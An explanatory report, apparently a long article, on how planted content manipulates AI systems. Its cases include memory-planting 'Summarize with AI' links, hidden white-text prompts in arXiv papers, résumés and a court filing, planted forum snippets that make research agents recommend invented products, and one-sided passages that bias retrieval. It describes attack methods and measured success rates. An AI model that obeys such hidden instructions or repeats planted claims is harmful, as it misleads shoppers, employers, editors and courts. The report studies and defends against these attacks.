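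Microsoft has published searches that organisations can run on emails and Teams messages to find links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words about remembering, trust or citation. Another search identifies who clicked. These searches can uncover an attempt before anyone notices a strange recommendation, and without anyone having to judge the assistant's later answers. But they miss links on ordinary web pages, so investigators would also need browser or network records. The search tool covers at most 30 days of raw data, while a note stored in an assistant's memory can last much longer. Private users have no security team to run such searches.

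The June post also describes an audit log that records when Copilot updates a memory. Microsoft says the goal is to trace a memory from the content Copilot processed to the answers the memory later influenced. Microsoft's design principles require each memory to include its source, and require the assistant to recheck a memory before using it. Cahyono likewise recommends storing the source. Storing it would address the main weakness, because a user may overlook a note about a preferred cloud provider but would probably notice one labelled as coming from a link on that provider's website.

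Comparing answers across users would do little to reveal a planted note. If one user in a thousand has it, even a 50-point rise in that person's target rate moves the overall rate by only 0.05 points. An affected user can make a better comparison by asking the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off, much as Hagar paired each answer given with a note to one given without it.

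## Hidden text addressed to AI reviewers and screeners

The "Summarize with AI" buttons plant a note in an assistant's memory to influence later conversations. An author can also add text to a document that addresses the AI system judging it, hoping for a better verdict, such as a higher score for a research paper or a place on a job shortlist. The target is then the author or the author's work, and the baseline is the verdict the same system would give without the added text.

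In mid-2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review, in which other researchers judge whether it deserves publication. The instructions, in white or tiny type, were one to three sentences long and asked AI tools to praise the paper or leave out its faults. Most of the papers were about computer science, and their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University.

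Zhicheng Lin analysed the incident in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). According to Search Engine Journal, he counted 18 papers and sorted their hidden instructions into four types, from blunt commands to detailed evaluation frameworks that look like real reviewing criteria. Both counts cover only publicly available papers. Conferences receive many others in confidence, so the total may be higher.

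A co-author at KAIST called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would not go ahead at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A co-author at Waseda defended it as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though many conferences forbid it.

### How much hidden text changes a review

It isn't clear that the instructions on arXiv achieved anything. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers added one of them to papers and had GPT-4o review each version five times. GPT-4o ignored the request to leave out negatives, and it wrote positive reviews with very high ratings both with and without the hidden text. Lin found that hidden instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for a negative review or critical comments.

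Larger experiments found clearer effects. Lin cites research in which manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared many models on papers from three machine-learning conferences held between 2022 and 2025. It focused on papers that a model had scored below 8 without hidden text, because a paper with top marks cannot score higher. With the hidden text added, several models gave much higher scores and made fewer negative remarks. The GPT-5 family was far more resistant. The wording of the instruction mattered most, but its position in the paper also had an effect.

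Selecting papers with low scores may exaggerate the effect a little. If a model's scores vary from run to run, some papers scored low the first time by chance and would have scored higher the second time anyway. This can't explain why the GPT-5 models behaved so differently from the others, because the researchers selected papers for them in the same way.

Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin ran 100 real papers through ChatGPT and Gemini and collected 42,000 outputs. Search Engine Journal reports that the researchers' instructions to review a paper positively succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems. It doesn't give the change in score or the model versions, so this result is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's resistance. The instructions may have been better. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes how an attacker can repeatedly test an instruction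 on a substitute reviewer and improve it, which raises scores more reliably than a fixed instruction does.

An author who hides text in a paper can't be sure it will work, because the reviewer may not use AI, may use a model that resists hidden instructions, or may ask the model for a list of weaknesses.

### Why an inflated review looks normal

Suppose a model would have given a paper 5 out of 10 but gives it 7 because of a hidden instruction. The review still contains a description of the method, some praise and a request for another experiment. Editors see reviews like this for every decent paper. Since GPT-4o reviewed papers generously even without a hidden instruction, a favorable review is only weak evidence of manipulation. Omissions are even harder to notice, because an editor who hasn't studied the paper closely won't know that the review left out a flaw in the statistics. A content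 filter has nothing to flag in either case, because the review contains only polite academic prose.

The model is exposed because it receives the reviewer's request and the text of the paper as one sequence of tokens. Software that extracts text from a PDF usually drops the type's colour and size, so a sentence hidden from people looks like any other sentence to the model. Developers can mark the document as outside text, as they do to protect an assistant's memory, but the model has to learn the distinction, and a sentence in the document can still affect every word that comes after it. Torrielli and colleagues call this failure "contextual blindness".

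Search Engine Journal concludes that this is not a bug that developers could patch. However, the GPT-5 models' resistance suggests that training can at least greatly reduce the problem. A model can learn to ignore an instruction to give high marks, but it still has to give some consideration to a claim that the results are important. An autorater that checks training data for bias has the same problem, since whoever wrote the data can include text addressed to the autorater.

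### What applicants hide in their résumés

Employers also use language models to sort job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, which sells recruitment software. The detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening. In the collection that goes back furthest, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

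Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Those applicants hid lists of skills, descriptions of experience or text about the job. Some did this in 2019, before screening with language models was common, probably to get past keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues count all of this as prompt injection. If the term covers only text that a system reads as an instruction, about 140 résumés qualify, or one in 1,400.

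The researchers call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but the true figure could be higher or lower. They estimate that about one in seven of the résumés their main detector flagged was a false positive. They also found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that both of their detectors had passed, but a sample that small could miss a rate of up to about 3%, which is higher than the rate they detected.

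Zhang and colleagues counted attempts but did not measure whether the applicants gained anything. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with invented résumés in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked two models to rank ten applicants for an IT support job. One applicant's résumé contained an extra sentence, which was either praise with no new facts or an order to rank the applicant above everyone else. In some tests all ten applicants had five years of experience, and in others five of them had ten years. The table gives the average number of places gained.

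| Model | Praise, all applicants equal | Order, all applicants equal | Praise, less experienced applicant | Order, less experienced applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among ten equal applicants the average place is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5. On DeepSeek, a single sentence of praise produced nearly that gain. The less experienced applicants would normally take places six to ten, an average of eight, so a gain of 6.5 puts one of them first or second. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker applicants "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. That seems too mild for the effect of the instruction on DeepSeek, although it may fit the praise, which moved a less experienced applicant up in only 41% of rounds.

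The advantage shrinks as more applicants add the hidden sentence. On DeepSeek, it had almost disappeared among equal applicants once about 80% of them had added the sentence. If only 1% of real applicants hide anything, most of those who do will compete only against applicants who don't, and the method works best in that case.

The experiment is narrow. It covers one job description, measures quality only by years of experience, and tests two models, one of which, GPT-4o-mini, is now old. Real employers also have people look at the shortlist.

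### Searching for hidden text, and why it doesn't catch persuasion

*ResumeShield* (2026) describes a weakness of hidden text. The text must survive extraction to reach the model, but it must also stay invisible to anyone who looks at the page. An employer can therefore compare the extracted text with the visible page and look for text that only the model would read.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors on this principle. The cheaper one, which costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, checks the file's layout for text that a person couldn't see, then has a language model judge whether the hidden passage is an attempt at manipulation or an accident. The other gives a model pictures of the pages along with the extracted text and has it identify any text missing from the pictures. It takes 25 seconds, compared with about one for the first detector, and sometimes reports that visible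 text is hidden.

Detectors that look only at the wording did badly on the same material. In a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text, PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. The researchers chose the 100 from résumés that both of their new detectors had flagged, which favours those detectors. But the others failed mainly because a list of programming languages is normal in a résumé and only the white type makes it suspicious, which would be a problem in any test set.

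A person still needs to check each flagged résumé. The researchers checked 100 résumés that only the cheaper detector had flagged, and 40 of those flags were wrong. Typical causes were decorative text in the background colour and remnants left by document-conversion software. An employer who automatically rejected every flagged applicant would turn away some people simply because of the template they used.

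None of this helps against visible text. Baxi and colleagues gave the models plain text, so their sentence of praise would presumably work just as well in ordinary black type. A recruiter who saw it would think the applicant boastful and might not suspect manipulation.

Visible wording can also raise the scores of research papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, describes rewriting that changes how a paper reads but not its scientific meaning. In one experiment with three AI reviewers, this succeeded in 75.1% of cases and added an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. In another, the gain was 0.45 points. These gains are smaller than the largest ones from hidden instructions, but a search for hidden text won't find the rewriting, because human readers can see all of it. It would also be almost impossible to ban, because journals want authors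 to write well, and an author who tries ten versions of an abstract on a chatbot and submits the one it rates highest has only edited the paper.

### A court filing with a second message

Matthew Elliott was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group over access to health records. On 24 July 2026, he filed a motion that contained tiny white text on a white background. The text instructed any AI model that read the document to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling by the clerk as an error. It had no effect, and the court noticed it because two of his filings had more white space than the others.

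*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text "had no impact on a ruling", but it punished Elliott for the attempt. The judge, Walter Spader, compared the text to a private communication with the court, which the other side can neither see nor answer. He added that Elliott could have addressed any AI reader in visible text, and took the fact that Elliott hid it as evidence of a malicious purpose. Elliott had hidden more messages after a warning, including a link to a cartoon, but the court only required him to file on paper. It chose this mild penalty because it stops the abuse without ending his lawsuit.

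The hidden text could have reached opposing lawyers as well as the court. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) points out that lawyers now routinely run an opponent's documents through AI. A lawyer who relied on a slanted summary might overlook a weakness in the other side's argument.

A Brazilian labour court had a similar case in May 2026, but there an AI system really was reading the filings. Two lawyers had hidden an instruction not to challenge their attached documents. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that the court's system, Galileu, caught the passage before it reached the model. The lawyers were fined about US$16,000, a tenth of the sum at stake.

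Elliott told reporters that he had been auditing the court. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* quotes his argument that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI system would respond to it and so reveal that it had read the document. But an audit needs a response that only a machine would give, and his text asked for agreement. If the court had ruled in his favour, he couldn't have known whether an AI had obeyed him or a judge had found his motion convincing.

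Lin rejects the "lazy reviewers" defence for much the same reason. An author who wanted to catch reviewers using AI could have told the AI to refuse to review the paper. The papers on arXiv instead contained hidden requests for praise, which help their authors and expose nobody. The defence also doesn't apply where publishers allow reviewers to use AI. Nikkei Asia reports that Springer Nature permits it for parts of the review process, while Elsevier bans it.

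### When the conference hides the text

Conference organisers have since set real traps of this kind. One reason to do so is that it is technically very hard to prove that a language model wrote a review, as *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) notes. For ICML 2026, Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, led an effort to put hidden text into every submitted paper. A model that reads the text leaves a recognisable mark in the review, and the organisers can search for it. A reviewer who never gave the file to an AI system is very unlikely to produce the mark by chance.

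The organisers detected 506 reviewers who had used language models despite being assigned to a policy that barred their use, according to ICML figures quoted in *AI's latest casualty*. Of these, 51 had used them in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed those 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These belonged to 398 "reciprocal" reviewers, who review other people's papers in return for having their own considered.

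The real number of offenders was probably higher, since models don't always leave the mark. Torrielli and colleagues tried a similar method, which worked in 94% of cases on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini. Someone who reads the paper and then has a chatbot write the review from notes would also go undetected, because the chatbot never receives the file.

Authors may not do the same. *Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, a blog post about the conference's policy, says that ICML's rules explicitly forbid authors from using hidden prompts, and that those who do can lose all their submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds that the conference keeps a list of people who have broken its ethical rules and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.

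ICML can defend this difference in treatment. Its own hidden text is meant to add a mark to the review without changing the verdict, so it should not help or hurt any paper. The reviewers it caught had broken a rule that applied to them, and the organisers are responsible for enforcing it. Authors have no such authority, and they have a strong interest in the result.

Scientists still disagree about whether conferences should use hidden text to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has also used it. One critic, Atito, calls it a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the larger problems of peer review, and thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure". Shah calls the method "viable and feasible" and points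 to the hundreds of reviewers it caught.

The penalties may also be unfair. Most papers in this field have several authors, so rejecting a reviewer's papers punishes co-authors who may not have known how the reviewer worked. The trap will probably become less effective now that reviewers know about it, because anyone who can search a file for an author's hidden text can find the organisers' text too. A reviewer who finds hidden text may not know who put it there, and could report an author for a sentence the conference inserted.

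## Web pages and comments planted to win recommendations

A company that wants an assistant to recommend its deodorant must first get the assistant to find its page among millions of others, whereas an applicant who hides text in a résumé can count on the employer's software to read the file. Three tests from 2026 suggest that getting found can be easy on subjects that few people write about. Two put invented claims on real websites and the third simulated comments on forums such as Reddit, all in ordinary visible text.

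### From a question to a recommendation

An assistant with web access first turns the user's question into search queries. A request for the best suppliers of a service can lead to searches for comparisons, best-of lists, reviews and forum threads, according to Search Engine Journal. This helps small websites. Thousands of pages compete for "best deodorant", but far fewer discuss whether magnesium deodorant irritates sensitive skin, so a page on that subject can rank well if the assistant searches for it.

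A search system then ranks pages by how well they match each query. Many systems compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. For a query with embedding $q$ and a page with embedding $d$, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Two texts on the same subject usually score higher than two texts on different subjects. The score doesn't measure whether a page is true or who wrote it, so a seller can raise a page's score by using the words that customers use. Large search engines also use a site's reputation, which favours a comment on a well-known forum over a page on a new website.

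The assistant often reads very little of the text behind each search result. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines three research systems. Because Reddit blocks simple downloads, these systems normally see only a Reddit page's snippet, the extract of about 25 words shown with a search result. Thirteen words added to that snippet make up about a third of what the model reads from the page.

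Finally, the model writes an answer that names a few products. A shopper looking at search results can see that a link leads to the manufacturer's own site, but in the answer the manufacturer's claim appears in the assistant's words, and the shopper has to check the citation to learn where it came from.

Businesses have tried to influence search rankings for decades and now spend more than $80 billion a year on it. The equivalent for AI answers is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Aggarwal and colleagues formalised it in 2024 and found that quotations, statistics, citations and an authoritative tone affect whether a source appears in an answer. Nestaas and colleagues showed that text on a web page can bias a model towards a chosen product, which they called preference manipulation. Most of this early work assumed that the model would receive the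 page, while the 2026 tests also cover the search step.

### An invented champion and an invented deodorant

Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, had heard that people were changing AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. He tried it himself, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his little-visited personal site, he wrote that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists and posted results from an imaginary South Dakota contest that placed him near the top. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries were citing his ranking, according to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*.

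No other page contradicted Germain on the subject he had chosen, and practically nobody would have asked about it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's record of searches for it is a flat line.

Deana Burke, a marketer, chose a market with real competitors. To get a baseline, she sent Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini about 8,700 requests for advice on what to buy. According to Dataiads, a company that writes about AI shopping for brands, Native appeared in 81% of the answers about natural deodorants and was the first choice of all three models. On 2 July 2026, Burke paid $11.25 for a web address and spent about an hour building a three-page site for Morrowen, a deodorant that didn't exist. She added one post on the publishing platform Substack and then left the project alone for 30 days. She wrote no fake reviews and paid for no coverage.

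Three weeks after the launch, ChatGPT with web search put Morrowen first in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium. it-daily reports that one answer placed the invented brand ahead of a real one backed by clinical studies. Morrowen did not appear in answers to 13 broader questions, such as requests for the best deodorant, or when Burke turned web search off. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it, but MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), a short summary of an Inc. magazine article, says that "other LLMs" recommended it too.

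Nobody else had heard of Morrowen, so its baseline was zero and Burke's pages must have caused the four mentions. But four answers are too few to estimate the rate reliably. A brand that comes first only half the time would still come first in four straight answers one time in sixteen. The 13 failures are just as informative, because they were on the questions most customers ask. Burke got her brand into a small part of the market without affecting Native's position.

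Marketing companies have reported similar results. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works for the search marketing software company Ahrefs, describes spreading three false stories about an invented maker of luxury paperweights. Almost every AI tool he tried used them. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the agency Fractl got models to recommend a fictional company in "up to 100%" of runs, which is the best case rather than the average. Ahrefs and Fractl both benefit if brands worry about AI answers.

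AI assistants sometimes recommend shopping pages that belong to criminals. Podqi tested assistants with questions about where to buy 151 brands (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Perplexity showed a risky shop in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. The results were worst for smaller brands, which fits the idea that planted pages succeed where they have little competition. But the test doesn't show that the shops wrote anything for AI systems. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* says only that researchers suspect stores imitating the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley of doing so.

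### Thirteen words on a forum

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech ran a much larger test. They put 176 questions to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source deep-research agents that break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. The questions were in 11 groups, which covered subjects such as antivirus software, brunch and how to cancel an internet contract. All three agents used Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini.

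The agents kept retrieving the same pages, so their many searches may not dilute the influence of any one page. Pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and YouTube pages, made up 17–23% of what they found. In at least ten of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved one of these pages for two or more questions. OmniThink found the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group that compared products.

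The researchers posted nothing online. When a chosen page came up in an agent's search, their software added about 13 words to the snippet in favour of an invented product or business. They then counted how often the final report named it:

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{agent receives text}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{agent receives text})$$

The table gives the percentages for planted text on a single page per group.

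| Agent | Received the text | Cited the page | Named the target | Named it, among runs that received the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The 38–51% highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from the last column, which counts only runs in which the search returned the page. Across all runs, the agents named the target in 22–37% of reports. They never named it without having received the text, so the baseline was zero, as with Morrowen.

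The researchers made the attack easier by choosing each page based on what the agents had retrieved, which an outsider would have to estimate from ordinary searches. But they also made it harder by always putting the planted words at the end, where a model is less likely to use them. When they gave the agents whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, and planted longer passages in three threads, the agents still named the target in 18–31% of reports, even though the planted text was at most 4% of what they had retrieved.

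The planted text's effect depended on the subject. When agents received the text, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. The researchers guess that the model is more likely to discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the agents never received the planted text, probably because official health sites dominate the search results.

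After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements recognised that people were already planting such comments, and changed their practices. The researchers then ran a second experiment. They adapted 460 questions from supplement forums, many about substances with little evidence behind them, and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. It did so in 46 reports, or 10%. A false recommendation for a supplement is riskier than one for an invented deodorant, because it could lead someone to swallow something harmful.

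These results don't carry over directly to the products most people use. Antipov (2026), *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"), is a Russian news report on a study that never attacked ChatGPT, because doing so would have meant posting false claims on the live web. The researchers could only count the citations from two commercial agents. Pages that the public can write on supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 in OpenAI's agent. GPT-4o-mini is also dated, and a newer model might be harder to convince.

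### Why the checks let it through

Prompt-injection detectors miss planted recommendations because the planted text contains no commands, and perplexity filters make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones and found that the planted text read more smoothly, so a filter that rejects awkward language would remove real users' comments first.

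Checking the final report didn't help either. Each manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another. That comparison favors the attacker, because reports on different questions should differ, so two clean reports on the same question would make a better baseline. But similarity scores are a poor test with either baseline, since adding one restaurant barely changes a 500-word report.

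The simplest defence is to ignore forums. When the researchers blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, and that blocking also removes the experience of real customers. People often add "Reddit" to a search to find that experience. Another option is to have a model judge each forum snippet, which would add 7–11% to the number of model calls. This is reasonable to try, but the researchers don't report how many planted snippets it would catch.

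### Making a competitor's page disappear

A manipulator can also gain by keeping a competitor's page out of the search results. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this method. One of its co-authors is Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University, whom Marketplace interviewed after the deodorant test. The researchers added ten tokens to documents to hide them from retrieval systems built on language models. Their simulated attacker can edit a page, as a Wikipedia contributor can, but doesn't know what the question will be or which system will search for the page.

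The method exploits the way embeddings group texts by subject. The added tokens move a page's embedding away from those of other pages on its subject and from those of relevant queries. The researchers chose the tokens using one model and tested them on seven others, measuring the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 50 results. Averaged over four subjects, the share fell from 44.2% to 37.5% on the most affected model and from 33.3% to 32.9% on the least affected.

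These effects on test collections are modest, and nobody has shown them in a commercial assistant. But a hidden page leaves even less to check than a planted one. A filter that inspects retrieved documents can't check a page that wasn't retrieved, and a more careful second ranking can't restore a page that the first stage dropped, so the answer recommends other products.

The study doesn't explain Burke's success, because she did the opposite. When the researchers reversed their method to make an unrelated document appear, its share of top-50 places rose from 0.23% to 0.60%. They say moving a page higher for questions it already fits "may be not promising". Burke's page already matched the questions, so she didn't need such a technique.

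### Where honest marketing ends

A deodorant maker that publishes real test results may use the same headings, statistics and customer questions as a fraudster to get ChatGPT to recommend it more often. Search Engine Journal divides such material into "grounding" (evidence that an assistant can inspect), "shaping" (visible but slanted material) and "poisoning" (hidden material that works without the user's consent). It expects many marketing teams to start with grounding and slide into shaping.

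One possible rule would prohibit only concealment, which software can detect and which the judge in Connecticut took as evidence of malice. This would prohibit the instructions hidden in research papers but allow Morrowen and every forum comment in the Cornell study.

A rule against false claims would catch Morrowen. Sellers already have to tell the truth, and anyone can check whether a deodorant exists. But the rule would miss much promotion, which is opinion and neither true nor false. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, publishes dozens of lists of the best e-commerce platforms and ranks itself first in all of them. ChatGPT then recommends Shopify and cites those lists as evidence.

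Others would judge a text by why it was published. A rule based on purpose can cover a company that floods the web with pages, even if each claim on them is defensible. It is also the hardest rule to apply, because the purpose isn't visible in the text. The marketing agency Nectiv added a page for AI systems to its site that included the size of client it works with, and ChatGPT was repeating that detail within 48 hours. Nectiv wrote the page for machines, but a customer might want the same information.

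A fourth possibility is to ask whether the text makes clear who is speaking. Readers discount a seller's praise if they recognise it, but they can't do so when the seller poses as a customer. This test seems the best basis for a general rule because it separates the planted Reddit comment from the brand's own website without requiring anyone to prove a motive or judge the product. *Position* (2026), an academic paper on the risks of GEO, also names disclosure as one of the targets for governance. The rule works only if the assistant tells the shopper that the praise comes from the seller. Shopify's lists are on Shopify's own site, but if the assistant leaves that out, a shopper who reads only the answer gets what looks like independent advice.

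### Google's rules for AI answers

Google defines spam mainly by its purpose. Its policy used to cover techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into ranking content highly. On 15 May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, Search Engine Land reports. Google described the change as a clarification and created no new offences, according to PPC Land (2026). Ticong (2026) notes in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that the update followed the BBC's investigation. In the same week, Google published a guide to optimising pages for its AI features, Birdeye reports, so it doesn't regard all optimisation as spam.

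Morrowen fits the general definition but none of the specific offences very well. Burke hid no text and showed search engines the same pages as people. Three pages are hardly "scaled content abuse", Google's term for producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam, and could lower the site's ranking or remove it. That would affect Google's own results, but Gemini's answers hadn't included Burke's brand anyway. Google's action would not directly bind ChatGPT, which did recommend the brand.

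The planted forum comments fall into a similar gap. Google lists forum comments with optimised links as spam, but the Cornell snippets promoted a name and needed no link. Removing them is mostly up to the forum. According to Antipov, Reddit told reporters that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them. That check would not stop a marketer who typed a thirteen-word comment by hand.

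### Consumer law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, people who praise a product should disclose any connection with the seller that their audience wouldn't expect. A separate rule, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to create or buy reviews attributed to people who don't exist or haven't used the product.

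Burke presented her site as the brand's own, so she didn't disguise an advertisement as independent advice. She had no stock, so if she had taken orders for the deodorant, she would have plainly deceived her customers. A real manufacturer could publish the same three pages with true claims and break none of these rules, however often ChatGPT put it first. If the manufacturer posed as a happy customer on Reddit, it would probably be breaking the law, even if it wrote the comment for a machine, because the comment would mislead people too.

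In 2019 the FTC accused the skincare company Sunday Riley of having employees post reviews on Sephora's website from fake accounts. The company settled without paying a fine. The case concerned reviews meant for human shoppers, but the same reasoning would apply equally to reviews that an assistant later repeats.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has much the same effect. It bans traders from posing as consumers and from submitting or commissioning false reviews. It also requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking. That duty doesn't apply to Morrowen, because Burke spent the $11.25 on a web address and OpenAI received nothing for the recommendation.

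The EU's Digital Services Act addresses the platforms instead. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, lists a European Commission announcement that it has designated ChatGPT and Reddit under the act. The largest services must assess serious risks, including risks to consumer protection, and consider how deliberate manipulation of the service contributes to them. This approach seems better suited to planted pages than a case against one seller, because only the platform can see how often a brand appears across its users' answers.

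### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all its conditions are met, and the deodorant case fails several of them.

| Condition | The deodorant case |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | OpenAI does, while Burke only published web pages |
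| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful: ChatGPT repeated a page it had found |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable: a shopper can't choose well among products if one is imaginary |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Possible, although nobody could buy the product |
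| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Very unlikely for a deodorant |

The imaginary supplement would come closer to the ban because it could plausibly cause significant harm, but it would still be hard to show that the assistant's provider had deliberately deployed a deceptive technique. The recitals, which explain how to read the act, add that intent may be hard to presume where the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider couldn't reasonably foresee or control. After so many published tests, a provider could hardly call planted pages unforeseeable. But Article 5(1)(a) targets the design and use of the system, and failing to stop somebody else's deception is different from designing a system to deceive. The recitals also say that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself, so a truthful seller with a well-optimised website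 is unlikely to breach the ban.

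## True but one-sided passages on contested questions

Anyone who tried to buy Burke's deodorant would have found that it didn't exist. But someone who wants an assistant to argue against stricter limits on carbon emissions doesn't need to make anything up, because there are true arguments on both sides. An assistant that retrieves passages before it answers usually reads only a few. If a manipulator publishes enough true passages on one side, they can make up most of what the assistant reads, and the model then writes an accurate answer from one-sided material. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, tested how well this works and proposed a defence.

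### Five places for two sides

Suppose the assistant reads the five passages that best match the question. The table shows hypothetical search results before and after a manipulator publishes four true passages about the costs of regulation.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flood damage that lower emissions would prevent (for) | A steelworks that closed after limits tightened (against) |
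| 2 | Jobs lost in heavy industry (against) | Electricity bills of poor households (against) |
| 3 | How the present limits work (neutral) | Factories that moved abroad (against) |
| 4 | Jobs gained in renewable energy (for) | What small firms spend on compliance (against) |
| 5 | Higher heating costs (against) | Flood damage that lower emissions would prevent (for) |

After the manipulation, the passage about renewable energy is still in the database, but it now ranks eighth, too low to be given to the model. If a passage in favour counts as +1 and one against as −1, the average of the passages the model receives has fallen from 0 to −0.6.

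In Wu and Saxena's example, the original answer says that the scientific consensus supports stricter limits and that economic models suggest a net gain in jobs over the long term. The manipulated answer says the limits would help the environment, but warns of widespread job losses in manufacturing and casts doubt on whether the policy is feasible. A reader who saw only the manipulated answer would have no reason to think it odd.

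### Measuring which side a passage takes

To measure such a change over hundreds of questions, Wu and Saxena score each text's stance using the text's embedding, the same list of numbers that search systems use for ranking. They hypothesize that if several passages discuss the same question and differ mainly in stance, their embeddings will differ most along the direction of stance.

They take a small set of passages with different views on one question and put the embeddings into a matrix $\mathbf{E}$, one row per passage. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the direction $\mathbf{u}$ along which the rows are most spread out. The polarization score (PS) of any passage $d$ on that question is the projection of its embedding $\mathbf{e}(d)$ onto this direction:

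$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{polar}}=\arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert=1}\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{u}),\qquad \text{PS}(d)=\mathbf{u}_{\text{polar}}^{\top}\,\mathbf{e}(d)$$

This example uses two numbers, though real embeddings contain hundreds. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and a passage at (0.5, −0.5) scores −0.1.

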